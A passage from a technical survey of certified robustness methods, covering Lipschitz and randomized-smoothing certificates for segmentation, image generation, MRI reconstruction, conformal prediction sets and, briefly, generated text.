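At a radius of 0.1, they certify almost 82% of all pixels on the same dataset, but the certificate for people guarantees almost nothing. People cover a small part of most street scenes, so a budget that is small for the whole map can affect most of their pixels.

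### Speed and accuracy on street scenes

Massena and colleagues compared their Lipschitz network with SegCertify on Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They counted abstentions as errors. They ran SegCertify on only 100 images because smoothing is slow. SegCertify used an ordinary DeepLabV3 trained on noisy images.

| Input radius | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Network runs per image | Time per image |
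|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 81.8% | 1 | about 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, σ = 0.3 | 53.5% | 60 | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 83.1% | 80 | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 77.3% | 1 | about 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.4 | 38.9% | 60 | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 84.8% | 120 | 63.3 s |

With enough runs, SegCertify certifies slightly more pixels at a radius of 0.1 and clearly more at 0.17. It does poorly with 60 runs because of the correction for a million tests. With that correction, a pixel needs about 95 unanimous runs to pass at a radius of 0.17 and σ = 0.2, so 60 are never enough. Stronger noise lowers the required agreement but makes the network less accurate.

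The time difference is about 600-fold, but much of it probably comes from the software. Doubling the number of runs from 60 to 120 added only 3 seconds, so most of the minute was not spent running the network. It was probably spent on the statistical test for each pixel, whose computing time Massena and colleagues mention. The result of that test depends only on how many runs agree, so with 120 runs a table of 121 values could replace a million calculations. In the experiments on localized smoothing, computing the per-pixel certificates took too little time to measure. At roughly 0.05 seconds per run, 120 runs would take 6 seconds, which is about 60 times as long as the Lipschitz network takes and still too slow for video.

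SegCertify's lead at 0.17 could come from a tighter bound or from a more accurate base model. To separate the two, Massena and colleagues ran both certificates on the same Lipschitz network, using small photographs of pets and a radius of 0.1. SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to beat the Lipschitz bound. This suggests that its lead on Cityscapes, where it used 120 copies, came mainly from its more accurate base model.

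The Lipschitz constraint reduces accuracy. Trained for accuracy alone, the constrained network classified 92.1% of Cityscapes pixels correctly with a mean IoU of 51.8%, compared with 94.4% and 64.6% for the same architecture without the constraint. Its score gaps were also too small for useful certificates. Massena and colleagues therefore trained the certified networks with a loss that favours larger gaps, which reduced accuracy further. They acknowledge that their networks struggle to match the best smoothed models when time is not limited.

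### Output changes that no image can produce

The joint bound is tighter than separate counting but still pessimistic. It covers every output within L·ε1 of the clean one, including outputs that no nearby image produces. In the worst case, the scores of the weakest pixels move just enough to change their classes, wherever those pixels are, and all other scores stay the same. A real network computes the scores of neighbouring pixels from overlapping parts of the image, so changing one usually changes the others too.

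More generally, images near x can reach only a small part of the outputs that the bound allows, because an image has far fewer values than the scores computed from it. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 3 million values, while its scores for 19 classes number about 20 million. The constant L also describes the most sensitive direction at the most sensitive input, and most perturbations of most images have less effect.

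Massena and colleagues attacked 500 of the pet photographs with three methods designed for segmentation and kept the most damaging result for each image. At small budgets, the accuracy under attack was close to the certified value, but the gap widened as the budget grew. They attribute this partly to unreachable outputs and partly to the attacks possibly missing the worst perturbation.

Excluding the unreachable outputs exactly would require analysing the network around each image, which would make the method slow. Massena and colleagues propose using receptive fields instead, as the graph certificate does. If two pixels depend on separate parts of the image, the attacker has to divide the input budget between them. Accounting for this would rule out some of the outputs that the joint bound now allows.

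## Generated and reconstructed images

When a network outputs an image, the percentile lemma can bound each pixel value separately, but such bounds don't show whether the whole image still looks the same. Kumar and Goldstein therefore applied center smoothing with distances between whole images. They tested it on a network that generates photographs and on small networks that compress or reconstruct them.

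### A generator with a perceptual distance

The generator was BigGAN, trained on ImageNet. It turns a list of 128 numbers, called latent variables, into a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. The attacker makes small changes to the latent variables to try to get a different-looking image. LPIPS measured how different the images looked.

Kumar and Goldstein picked fifty latent vectors at random and certified input radii from 0.01 to 0.05, with ε1/σ equal to 1 or 1.5. They used Smooth-HD, their variant for large outputs, with 2,000 noisy copies for smoothing and 10,000 for the certificate. Each vector took about three minutes. They probably could not have used a ratio of 2, because the slack needed with only 2,000 copies would raise the required share of outputs just above 100%.

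These perturbations are tiny. If the latent variables follow a standard normal distribution, as is usual for such generators, a typical vector has a length of about 11.3 (√128), so a perturbation of 0.05 is about 0.4% of that. Kumar and Goldstein attribute the small radii to the small number of inputs. The noise moves the vector much farther than the attack does. At a ratio of 1, the noise moves it by about 11 times ε1, and the generator has to produce similar images over that whole distance.

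LPIPS is a squared distance, so the certificate is 10R̂ instead of 3R̂. To guarantee a distance of 0.3 at a ratio of 1.5, about 97% of the noisy images must lie within 0.03 of the returned image. The certified radius grew faster with ε1 than in the other experiments, and Kumar and Goldstein attribute this to the factor of 10. Squaring probably contributes too. For small changes to a smooth generator, doubling the noise roughly doubles the differences between activations, so LPIPS roughly quadruples.

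Smoothing hardly changed the pictures. The returned image is always one that BigGAN produced from a noisy latent vector, so it lacks the blur that averaging many images would cause.

### A bound measured by another network

The proof uses only the relaxed triangle inequality of LPIPS, which holds for squared differences between any activations, so the certificate would be valid even if the recognition network inside LPIPS were untrained. If that network gave the same activations for every image, every certificate would be zero. A small ε2 can therefore mean either that the generator is stable or that the recognition network is insensitive.

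The second explanation is less worrying for BigGAN because attacks on learned distances usually choose pixels freely, whereas an attacker who controls only the latent variables would have to find nearby vectors from which BigGAN produces two images that look different to people but similar to the recognition network. No theorem rules out such pairs. A developer could look for them by recomputing the certificate with a different recognition network, or by showing people pairs of images at the certified distance.

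LPIPS averages over positions, so a change that covers 1% of the image adds only a hundredth of its local distance to the total. A small LPIPS bound may therefore allow a face in the background to change completely.

### Total variation on digits and small photographs

For handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), Kumar and Goldstein used the image total variation distance. They certified two tasks:

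- **Compression.** An autoencoder reduces the image to a few numbers, 256 in these experiments, and restores it from them. The attacker perturbs the image.
- **Reconstruction.** The network receives 256 measurements, each a randomly weighted sum of all the pixel values. It converts them into a rough image by linear algebra and cleans that up with an autoencoder. The attacker perturbs the measurements.

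The number of measurements is about a third of the 784 unknown values in an MNIST image and about a twelfth of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. The input radii ranged from 0.2 to 1.0, and each certificate used a million noisy copies. Models trained without noise had weaker certificates, but these were still not vacuous.

The certified radius stayed well above what Kumar and Goldstein call the smoothing error, the distance between the smoothed model's output and the base model's. Neither quantity involves the original picture, so these results don't measure how accurately the networks restore it.

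Kumar and Goldstein's figure of 5,766 for CIFAR-10 is only half the true maximum, but it is useful because it equals the number of differences between neighbouring values in an image (31 × 31 positions, two directions, three colours). Dividing a certificate by it gives the average permitted change in contrast between neighbours. A certificate of 288, or 5% of that figure, would allow an average change of 0.05, about 13 steps out of 255.

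A certificate that is a small percentage of the maximum distance can still be a weak guarantee. Suppose an MNIST image shows a "1" as a white bar, 3 pixels wide and 20 tall, on black. Erasing the bar gives a distance of 46, the length of its outline in pixels, which is 3% of the MNIST maximum of 1,458. Moving the bar sideways by one pixel gives 84, a larger distance than erasing it. It is more informative to compare the certificate with the total variation of the output image, which equals the image's distance from a uniform grey picture. A certificate at or above that value doesn't rule out that the picture disappears.

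### Attacks on MRI reconstruction

Medical imaging involves the same reconstruction problem, with higher stakes. An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, which are the strengths of coarse and fine patterns in the image. Measuring all of them is slow, so scanners often skip many and a network fills in the rest. Antun and colleagues showed in 2019 that invisible perturbations could produce false structures in the reconstructed image.

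In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) tried to make the reconstruction show a specific false detail, a short white line in the middle of the image. Their attack searches for a small change to the measured frequencies that makes the reconstruction match the target image around the line and stay the same elsewhere. It doesn't need a fully measured reference scan.

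The attacks targeted two pretrained networks, UNet and VarNet, on knee and brain scans from the public fastMRI dataset. The table compares average results for clean and attacked images across the scans. The inputs are images computed directly from the incomplete measurements. Structural similarity (SSIM) is 1 for identical images.

| Network | Scans | Relative error, inputs | Relative error, reconstructions | SSIM, reconstructions |
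|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | Knee, one coil | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| UNet | Knee, several coils | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| UNet | Brain, several coils | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| VarNet | Knee, several coils | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| VarNet | Brain, several coils | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

The damage varied a lot between scans and often spread beyond the target area. In some knee images, the shape of the joint changed. Buğday and colleagues identified the false structures themselves, so it is unclear how often a radiologist would be misled. They also count the attack as successful because its objective almost always fell to about 10⁻⁸ or less, but this is weak evidence. The objective is an average squared error, so 10⁻⁸ corresponds to an error of 0.0001 per pixel, 100 times the largest change they allowed in any measured value.

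Comparing each reconstruction with one from a classical method didn't reveal the attack, because standard quality scores were distributed almost identically for clean and attacked scans. Buğday and colleagues conclude that the field needs certified defences or detectors. They also acknowledge conflicting earlier findings. One study found classical methods just as vulnerable as neural networks, and another found neural networks resilient.

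### The conflict between stability and accuracy

A certificate would limit how far such an attack can change a reconstruction, but a small certified change can force the reconstruction to be wrong. Suppose two true images x₁ and x₂ are a distance D apart, while their measurements y₁ and y₂ lie within ε1 of each other. If a reconstruction map f has output radius ε2 at y₁, the triangle inequality gives

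D ≤ d(x₁, f(y₁)) + d(f(y₁), f(y₂)) + d(f(y₂), x₂) ≤ error on x₁ + ε2 + error on x₂.

So the two errors sum to at least D − ε2.

For example, let x₁ and x₂ show the same organ with and without a small tumour, at a distance of 10. If the certificate guarantees ε2 = 2, the reconstruction errors sum to at least 8, so at least one is 4 or more. A map that reconstructs both images to within 1 must have an output radius of at least 8. Better proof techniques and more noisy copies cannot lower this bound. Lowering it requires a measurement that separates the two images.

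If the two measurements are identical, any map that gives one output per measurement has ε2 = 0 for this pair, and the errors sum to at least D. *On the Existence of Optimal Set-Valued Decoders and Their Accuracy Bounds* (Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues, 2023) develops this case for general metrics and defines the kernel size as the largest distance between two possible images that can produce the same noisy measurement. Every method's worst-case error is at least half the kernel size, and the best method's is at most the full kernel size.

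They also describe the best method, which collects every possible image that fits the measurement and returns the point whose greatest distance to any of them is smallest. This resembles center smoothing, except that the ball around the returned point must contain every candidate instead of half of the noisy outputs. If only the images with and without the tumour fit, and the distance is Euclidean, the method returns their average, which shows a tumour at half strength. The average minimizes the worst error, but a doctor may find either of the two images more useful.

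### False details that the measurements cannot reveal

A hallucination is a realistic but false detail in a reconstructed image. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, in *The troublesome kernel* (2020; SIAM Review, 2025), trace hallucinations to the kernel of the measurement process, the set of image changes that leave all the measurements unchanged. When there are fewer measurements than pixels, the kernel always includes nonzero changes. Details that change the measurements only slightly cause similar problems.

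Their theorem on "detail transfer" considers an image x and a detail whose own measurements have size at most δ. Suppose a map with Lipschitz constant L reconstructs x plus the detail to within δ. Then, from the measurements of x alone, with any noise of size up to δ, the map still reconstructs x plus the detail, to within

(1 + 2L)δ.

In the proof, the measurements of x with noise lie within 2δ of the measurements of x with the detail, so the output moves by at most 2Lδ. The original reconstruction error adds δ. If L = 10 and δ = 0.01, the output is within 0.21 of an image that contains the false detail, so a detail of size 5 would appear almost in full.

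The detail carries over because the map in this theorem is guaranteed to be stable. A certificate around the hallucinated image would be valid.

Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a network to reconstruct a brain scan from 20% of its frequencies, after adding a thumb and a Mickey Mouse figure to the scan. The thumb clearly changed the measurements, but they had designed the mouse to lie in the kernel of the measurement operator, so it did not affect them. When the network was then given measurements of the brain without either detail, its reconstruction included the mouse but not the thumb.

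They also prove that a map that accurately reconstructs two images whose measurements nearly coincide must be unstable, and that the instability grows without limit as the map's accuracy improves. In the inequality above, L must be at least (D − sum of errors)/ε1. This applies to every reconstruction method, including classical ones, but training a network to very small error on many images makes this instability more likely.

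Random noise can cause a bad reconstruction without an attacker, because each bad perturbation is surrounded by a ball of other bad ones. For ordinary noise, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of this is above zero, so it could be tiny. The probability can approach 1 if the noise has a suitable small average offset. In one of the paper's examples, however, noise with no average offset made an MRI network erase a feature.

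*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to individual scans. For a given measurement, the feasible set contains all realistic images that match it within the noise level. If the two most distant members are D apart, any image a method returns is at least D/2 from one of them, and that one could be the true image. The paper proves that methods which always return realistic images hallucinate details of sizes up to D/2 if their outputs change too little under noise. The same holds if the outputs are consistent with the measurements and tightly concentrated.

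Iagaru and colleagues estimate D from a collection of images. Their algorithm simulates the measurements for each image, keeps the images whose measurements match the scan within the noise level, and takes the largest distance between any two of them. The result complements a robustness certificate by giving a lower limit on the error that even a stable method risks with this scan. Adding images to the collection can raise the estimate but never lower it, so a low value doesn't rule out a large error.

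They also prove that if a method's output is consistent with the measurements, any detail it hallucinates must be nearly invisible to the scanner, changing the measurements by at most twice the noise level. One could therefore check a reconstructed image by simulating a scan of it and comparing the result with the real measurements. A false detail that changed the measurements by more than this limit would fail the check. For attacks like that of Buğday and colleagues, this check might work better than a comparison with a classical reconstruction, but it cannot find false details that the scanner doesn't pick up.

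General image quality is a poor indicator of such errors. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a network for faster MRI. Quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the accelerated sequences, but 84.8% contained new artifacts.

### What "provably robust" means for trained estimators

Several methods try to make reconstruction robust through training. Their theorems usually concern the average error over many images, while a certificate bounds how much one given output can change.

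Jittering adds Gaussian noise to the measurements only during training, whereas randomized smoothing adds noise when the finished model runs. In *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023) judge an estimator by its robust risk, which is the largest squared error that any perturbation of size up to ε1 can cause, averaged over images and measurement noise.

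Jittering with the right noise level provably minimizes this risk in a simple setting. The task is denoising, so the measurement is the image plus noise. The true signals lie in a flat subspace, and the estimator is a symmetric linear map. The optimal estimator projects the measurement onto the subspace and then shrinks the result towards zero by a factor α. The exact result holds as the dimension of the subspace goes to infinity.

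For example, let the signal have average squared length 1, let the noise within the subspace have 0.25, and let ε1 = 0.5. Their formulas give:

| Trained for | Shrinkage factor α | Average squared error, no attack | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Attacks of size 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

Robustness reduces accuracy somewhat, and even the optimal estimator has a high worst-case error. Because this estimator is linear, its output can change by at most α times the perturbation, here 0.3, a bound that certifies every input. No such factor is known for a deep network. Krainovic and colleagues also trained U-nets with jittering, but they evaluated those with attacks. Jittering matched adversarial training for denoising with much less computation. It also helped with deblurring and MRI, though less than adversarial training.

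The theorem concerns denoising, where most of the conflict described above doesn't arise because images with close noise-free measurements are themselves close. For tasks such as MRI, Krainovic and colleagues only conjecture what the optimal estimator is, and they show that jittering generally doesn't produce the conjectured estimator. Iagaru and colleagues state that jittering doesn't protect against hallucinations, because making a map more stable doesn't shrink the feasible set. The two claims are compatible because an estimator with the lowest achievable risk can still return false details.

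*Distributionally robust* training prepares for a change in the whole population of measurements, for instance because a new scanner has different noise. van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems*, keep the true images fixed and let an adversary shift their measurements, as long as the average squared shift is at most s². If R is the average squared error before the shift and L the map's Lipschitz constant, the average squared error afterwards is at most

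(√R + L·s)².

With R = 0.04, L = 3 and s = 0.1, this gives (0.2 + 0.3)² = 0.25. The result grows with the Lipschitz constant L, so training should penalize a large L, and the penalty matters more as the expected shift grows. If the adversary may also change the true images, √(1 + L²) replaces L. In experiments on deblurring and CT, van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues found that their method was more robust than ordinary training.

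The bound doesn't protect individual patients. An adversary who leaves 99 of 100 scans alone can shift the remaining one by 1.0 and still have an average squared shift of 0.01. With L = 3, that scan's reconstruction could move by as much as 3. For a single scan, L gives the certificate ε2 = L·ε1, if someone has proved an upper bound on L for the trained network.

Lowering L improves this certificate but cannot remove the conflict. With L = 3, if two images are 5 apart but their measurements are only 0.1 apart, their reconstructions can be at most 0.3 apart, so the two reconstruction errors must sum to at least 4.7. If such pairs are rare in the training data, they barely affect the average that this training minimizes.

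## Probability distributions and prediction sets

Averaging works well for probability distributions, though poorly for boxes and images. Suppose a network is certain that a pedestrian is on the left in half of the noisy copies and on the right in the other half. The average distribution gives each side a probability of 0.5 and gives the road between them a probability of zero. A smoothed model can therefore return the average of the base model's distributions, and one formula bounds how far any attack can move that average.

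### A bound that holds for every network

For any event, such as "the next word is *no*", the base model gives a probability on each noisy copy z of the input, and the smoothed model returns the average of these probabilities. An attacker who moves the input from x to x′ changes only how often the noise produces each z, not the event's probability at that z.

The average therefore rises most when the base model gives the event a probability of 1 at every z that is more common around x′ than around x, and 0 everywhere else. This maximum rise equals the total variation distance between the noise distributions around x and x′, so no network can exceed it. The bound is a case of the data-processing inequality, under which processing two random inputs in the same way cannot make them easier to tell apart.

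With Gaussian noise, the copies that are more common around x′ are those closer to x′ than to x. The boundary lies halfway between the two inputs, so these copies have a total probability of Φ(ε1/2σ) around x′ and 1 − Φ(ε1/2σ) around x. The distance between the two smoothed distributions is therefore at most

2Φ(ε1/2σ) − 1.

The bound is 0.197 at ε1/σ = 0.5, 0.383 at 1 and 0.683 at 2. It does not depend on the number of outcomes, so a language model with 100,000 possible next words gets the same guarantee as a yes-or-no classifier. The argument also works for discrete noise, such as randomly deleted words.

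For a single event whose probability p is known, the smoothing bound is sharper than the total variation bound. After the attack, the event's probability is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε1/σ). If p = 0.01 and ε1/σ = 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about −2.33, and the probability can rise to at most Φ(−1.83), or about 0.034. The total variation bound would allow 0.207. The two bounds agree only for the event whose probability an attacker can change most, which in this example rises from 0.40 to 0.60.

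The probability of a rare event rises less in absolute terms but by a larger factor. A one-in-a-million outcome can become about ten times as likely at the same ratio. If the outcome is dangerous, that factor may matter more than the tiny change in total variation.

### One noisy run is enough

A system that only has to produce a random outcome, such as the next word, can add noise once, run the base model, and draw an outcome from the resulting distribution. This draws each outcome with exactly its averaged probability, so the system doesn't need to compute the average. The total variation bound holds without any estimation, so the guarantee needs no confidence level, and the system never abstains and runs the network only once.

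A single noisy run is less accurate than a majority vote because nothing averages out the errors that the noise causes. Suppose the network classifies 70% of the noisy copies of a photograph correctly. A majority vote over many copies is almost always right, but a single run is right only 70% of the time. At ε1/σ = 0.5, an attacker might reduce that 70% to 51%, while the vote would still give the correct label.

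A small output radius also requires strong noise. σ must be about four times ε1 to keep the distance below 0.1, and about 40 times ε1 to keep it below 0.01. The system must draw fresh noise for every run, since an attacker who knows the noise in advance can tailor a perturbation to it.

Center smoothing can certify the same distance, but its guarantee depends on how widely the base model's distributions scatter. In the pedestrian example, the two groups of distributions are at distance 1, so R̂ is 1 and the certificate of 3R̂ guarantees nothing. The averaged distribution can move by at most 0.197 at ε1/σ = 0.5. Center smoothing gives a tighter bound than this if the base model's distributions vary so little that R̂ is below about 0.066. It also returns a distribution that the network produced, while the average is often flatter.

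### Certificates from privacy research

The first certificates of this kind came from differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect a published result. If the record changes, the new probability of any event may be at most e^a times the old one, plus b. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues applied this definition to images in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), with pixels in place of the record. Their defence, PixelDP, uses the resulting bounds to check whether an attack could change an individual prediction.

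The total variation bound is the case a = 0, but other choices can be tighter. At ε1/σ = 0.5 and a = 1, the smallest valid b for Gaussian noise is about 0.007. The probability of an event can then rise from 0.01 to at most 2.72 × 0.01 + 0.007, or about 0.034, which matches the sharper bound. A common textbook formula gives b = 0.17 for the same noise, which raises the limit to almost 0.20. Privacy-based certificates can therefore be loose because of the formula used for b, even though the underlying principle is sound.

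Other researchers measured the overlap of the noise with Rényi divergences, as *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) notes. In 2020, Dvijotham and colleagues extended the approach to f-divergences. An f-divergence averages a convex function of the density ratio between two distributions, and processing cannot increase it either. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, equals ε1²/2σ² for the two Gaussians, which a standard inequality converts into a total variation bound of ε1/2σ. At the three ratios above, this bound is 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The last value guarantees nothing, because total variation cannot exceed 1, while the exact bound at that ratio is 0.683.

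Divergences are most useful when the noise makes the worst event hard to find. For Gaussian noise, Cohen and colleagues' half-space bound is the best possible. Cullen and colleagues rank this worst-case approach above certificates based on differential privacy or Rényi divergence.

### Certified confidence

A classifier's softmax scores, which are positive and add up to 1, form a probability distribution over labels. Majority voting discards most of this information, because a vote with 51% confidence counts as much as one with 99%. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) compared certified radii with confidence scores and found little correlation. Many ImageNet photographs had labels certified to a large radius despite low confidence scores.

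They therefore average the scores and certify that the average for the predicted class stays above a chosen threshold. The simple version is the bound for means with a range from 0 to 1. A tighter version uses how the scores are distributed. Choose score levels s₁ < s₂ < …, and let p₁, p₂, … be the shares of noisy copies that reach them. The average score after an attack is at least

s₁·Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ε1/σ) + (s₂ − s₁)·Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) − ε1/σ) + …

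Suppose the score for "cat" is 0.9 on 80% of copies and 0.3 on the rest, so the average is 0.78. At ε1/σ = 0.5, the simple bound guarantees an average of at least 0.61. A bound that uses the distribution of scores raises this to 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.634, or 0.68, because all copies score at least 0.3 and 80% score 0.9.

Kumar and colleagues give an extreme example in which the score is 0.55 on every noisy copy. The simple bound gives the same radius as it would for a network that is certain of the label on 55% of copies and certain of another on the rest, so the radius for staying above 0.5 is tiny. If the distribution of scores is known exactly, the radius is infinite. With their 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, the radius would be about 0.11σ from the simple bound and 1.17σ from the estimated distribution.

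Neither bound shows whether the confidence is justified, and checking that requires labelled data. A network might have a certified score of at least 0.9 on images that it labels correctly only 60% of the time.

### Conformal prediction and how an attack breaks it

Conformal prediction uses labelled data to turn a network's scores into sets of labels. Suppose a user wants sets that contain the true label 90% of the time. The procedure takes, for example, 99 labelled images that the network has not trained on, records the score of each image's true label, and uses the tenth lowest score as its threshold. For a new image, it returns every label whose score is at least the threshold. If the threshold is 0.15 and the scores are 0.6 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox", the set is {cat, dog}.

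The proof assumes only exchangeability, which makes the score of the new image's true label equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores. This score is among the lowest ten with probability 10%, and the set omits the true label only in that case. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, although a poor network gives large sets. The 90% coverage is an average over images, so it may be higher for easy images and lower for hard ones.

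An attacker breaks exchangeability by choosing a perturbation that lowers the true label's score. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) attacked ordinary prediction sets for CIFAR-10 images, and coverage fell to nearly zero under very small perturbations.

The remedy is to bound how far the attack can lower the score and relax the threshold by that amount. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues showed in 2022 that standard coverage fails under attack and proposed a smoothed version. Their version uses the simple bound on the average score but does not allow for sampling error. When Yan and colleagues added the correction, the sets grew until they contained every label. They then transformed the scores to make the sets smaller. A later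 method, CAS, uses the whole distribution of scores, as the tighter certificate for confidence does, but still needs thousands of noisy copies per image.

### A single binary certificate

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski replace the average score with a yes-or-no question: does a label reach a score of τ on at least a share p of the noisy copies? Their method, BinCP, works as follows for 90% coverage:

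1. Fix p, which was 0.6 in the main experiments.
2. For each calibration image, find the score that its true label reaches on 60% of the noisy copies. Choose τ from these scores in the usual conformal way. On clean images, the true label then passes the test with a probability of at least 90%.
3. Calculate how far an attack can lower a share of 0.6. The answer is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − ε1/σ), or about 0.40 at ε1/σ = 0.5.
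4. For a new image, return every label that reaches τ on at least 40% of its noisy copies.

If the true label would have passed at 60% on the clean image, it must pass at 40% on the perturbed one. The third step depends only on p and ε1/σ, so one calculation works for every image and label, while CAS needs a separate certificate at least for each calibration image.

The method also needs fewer samples. The binomial distribution gives tight limits for a share, but limits for an average score have to allow for unknown variation in the scores. BinCP kept its sets small with about 150 copies per CIFAR-10 image, while the sets from CAS grew sharply below 2,000. With 2,000 copies each, the average numbers of labels, out of ten, were:

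| Noise σ | Input radius | CAS | BinCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.06 | 1.58 | 1.48 |
| 0.12 | 0.25 | 7.08 | 2.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 2.05 | 1.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.79 | 2.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.82 | 3.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.06 | 2.77 | 2.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.22 | 3.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 5.71 | 4.29 |

At the smallest radius, stronger noise makes the sets larger because the network becomes less accurate. The sets grow much more if the network was not trained on such noise. When Zargarbashi and Bojchevski added noise of 0.5 to the inputs of a network trained with noise of 0.12, the sets contained an average of 8.8 of the ten labels at a radius of 0.06.

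The sets are also larger than 90% coverage requires. At σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.5, BinCP's sets contained the true label for 98.9% of test images. At a radius of about three times σ, every set contains all ten labels. The required share is then about 0.3%, and 2,000 copies are too few to rule out that a label which never reached τ has a true share that high.

### Certifying the coverage itself

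Whether a prediction set contains the true label is a yes-or-no event, so the smoothing bound can apply to it directly. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) adds noise once to each calibration image and once to the test image, then uses ordinary conformal prediction. If the clean coverage is c, the coverage under attack is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − ε1/σ). To guarantee 90% coverage under attack at ε1/σ = 0.5, the user calibrates for about 96.3% clean coverage.

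The bound applies to each image separately, but coverage is an average over images, so the proof must also show that the bound holds for the average. Suppose the true label is always in the set for half of the images and in the set with probability 0.8 for the others. The average is 0.9. At ε1/σ = 0.5, the second group can fall to 0.63, which lowers the average to 0.82. Applying the formula directly to 0.9 gives 0.78, which is a valid lower bound. This is true for any mix of images because the formula is a convex function of the coverage.

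The sets were about as large as those from BinCP with 64 to 128 runs per image. Processing 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a large network took under three minutes with one run per image, compared with almost six hours with 128. The method needs more calibration data when the ratio ε1/σ is larger. At a ratio of 2, the user has to calibrate for 99.95% coverage, which takes nearly 2,000 labelled images.

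The guarantee is also weaker than BinCP's. BinCP ensures that if the true label passes on the clean image, it also passes on the perturbed one, apart from sampling error. The one-run method guarantees coverage only on average over the noise. Its sets vary more from run to run, and an attacker who knows the noise can break the coverage.

Because the certified event is general, the true answer can also be a number and the prediction set an interval. A related bound covers average losses, such as the share of a class's pixels that a segmentation mask misses. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this bound on Cityscapes with an allowed miss rate of 15% and an input radius of 0.06. Pedestrians occupied only 1.6% of the image, but their mask covered 25% on average, compared with 19% without robustness.

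### Lipschitz networks and cheaper guarantees

A Lipschitz network needs no added noise, because its constant already limits how far each score can move. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) obtained sets averaging 111 labels on ImageNet, at a radius of 0.02 and 90% guaranteed coverage. CAS, with 1,024 noisy copies, returned all 1,000 labels. The Lipschitz method took 0.012 seconds per image and CAS took 7.9. But 0.02 is a very small radius, and Zargarbashi and colleagues, also using one run per image, report smaller sets than the Lipschitz method on CIFAR-10 at small radii.

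A user who wants small sets can instead leave them unchanged and estimate how far an attack could lower their coverage. Massena and colleagues do this with a separate batch of labelled images and prove limits that hold for every attack size at once. They found that an earlier theorem by Gendler and colleagues on the same question was wrong because of a mistake similar to overfitting, which using a separate batch avoids.

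Conformal methods can also reduce the computation needed for ordinary certificates. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) calibrates a quick test that approves or rejects a classifier's prediction. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the test took one run of the classifier, compared with 1,950 for the smoothing certificate, although choosing the label still took 50. The test approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for full smoothing. The guarantee is again an average over many inputs. At most 5% are approved even though an attack has changed their label, so the guarantee does not show that any particular approved prediction is stable.

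### Coverage is not a distance between sets

Robust conformal prediction certifies that the prediction set contains the true label under attack, but it doesn't certify that the set stays similar to the clean one. For example, if the true label is "cat" and an attack changes the set from {cat, lynx} to {cat, truck, ship}, both sets contain the true label, but they share only one of four labels, so their Jaccard distance is 0.75. The guarantee doesn't limit the set's size either, so an attacker may be able to make the sets too large to be useful.

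The shares that BinCP computes could also certify a distance. At ε1/σ = 0.5, the prediction set includes each label with a share of at least 40%. By the smoothing bound, no permitted attack can remove a label with a share above 60% or add one with a share below 23%. Suppose the shares are 95% for "cat", 50% for "dog", 30% for "fox" and 1% for "truck". The set is {cat, dog}. An attack cannot remove "cat" or add "truck", but it might remove "dog" and add "fox". The worst possible set is {cat, fox}, so the certified Jaccard distance is 2/3. In practice, each share would also need a margin for sampling error.

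## Generated text

Certificates for text classifiers, such as spam filters, are well developed. A typical one proves that editing up to six words of an email cannot change its label. Far fewer certificates exist for models that generate text, and most certify something simpler than the text itself.

Both kinds of model need noise that can be applied to text. Gaussian noise changes a photograph slightly, but *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that it is ill-defined for tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. One alternative is to delete words at random.

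### Random deletion and its bound

Deletion smoothing removes each word of the input independently with probability p and runs the base model on what is left. Suppose an attacker replaces k words, and imagine applying the same random deletions to the original text and the altered one. With probability p^k, the deletions remove all k replaced words. The two shortened texts are then identical, and so are the base model's outputs. The outputs can differ only in the remaining cases, so no event's probability changes by more than

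1 − p^k.

This bounds the total variation distance between the two output distributions. Like the Gaussian version, the bound holds for every base model and requires no sampling. For p = 0.9, it is 0.1 for one replaced word, 0.41 for five and 0.65 for ten.

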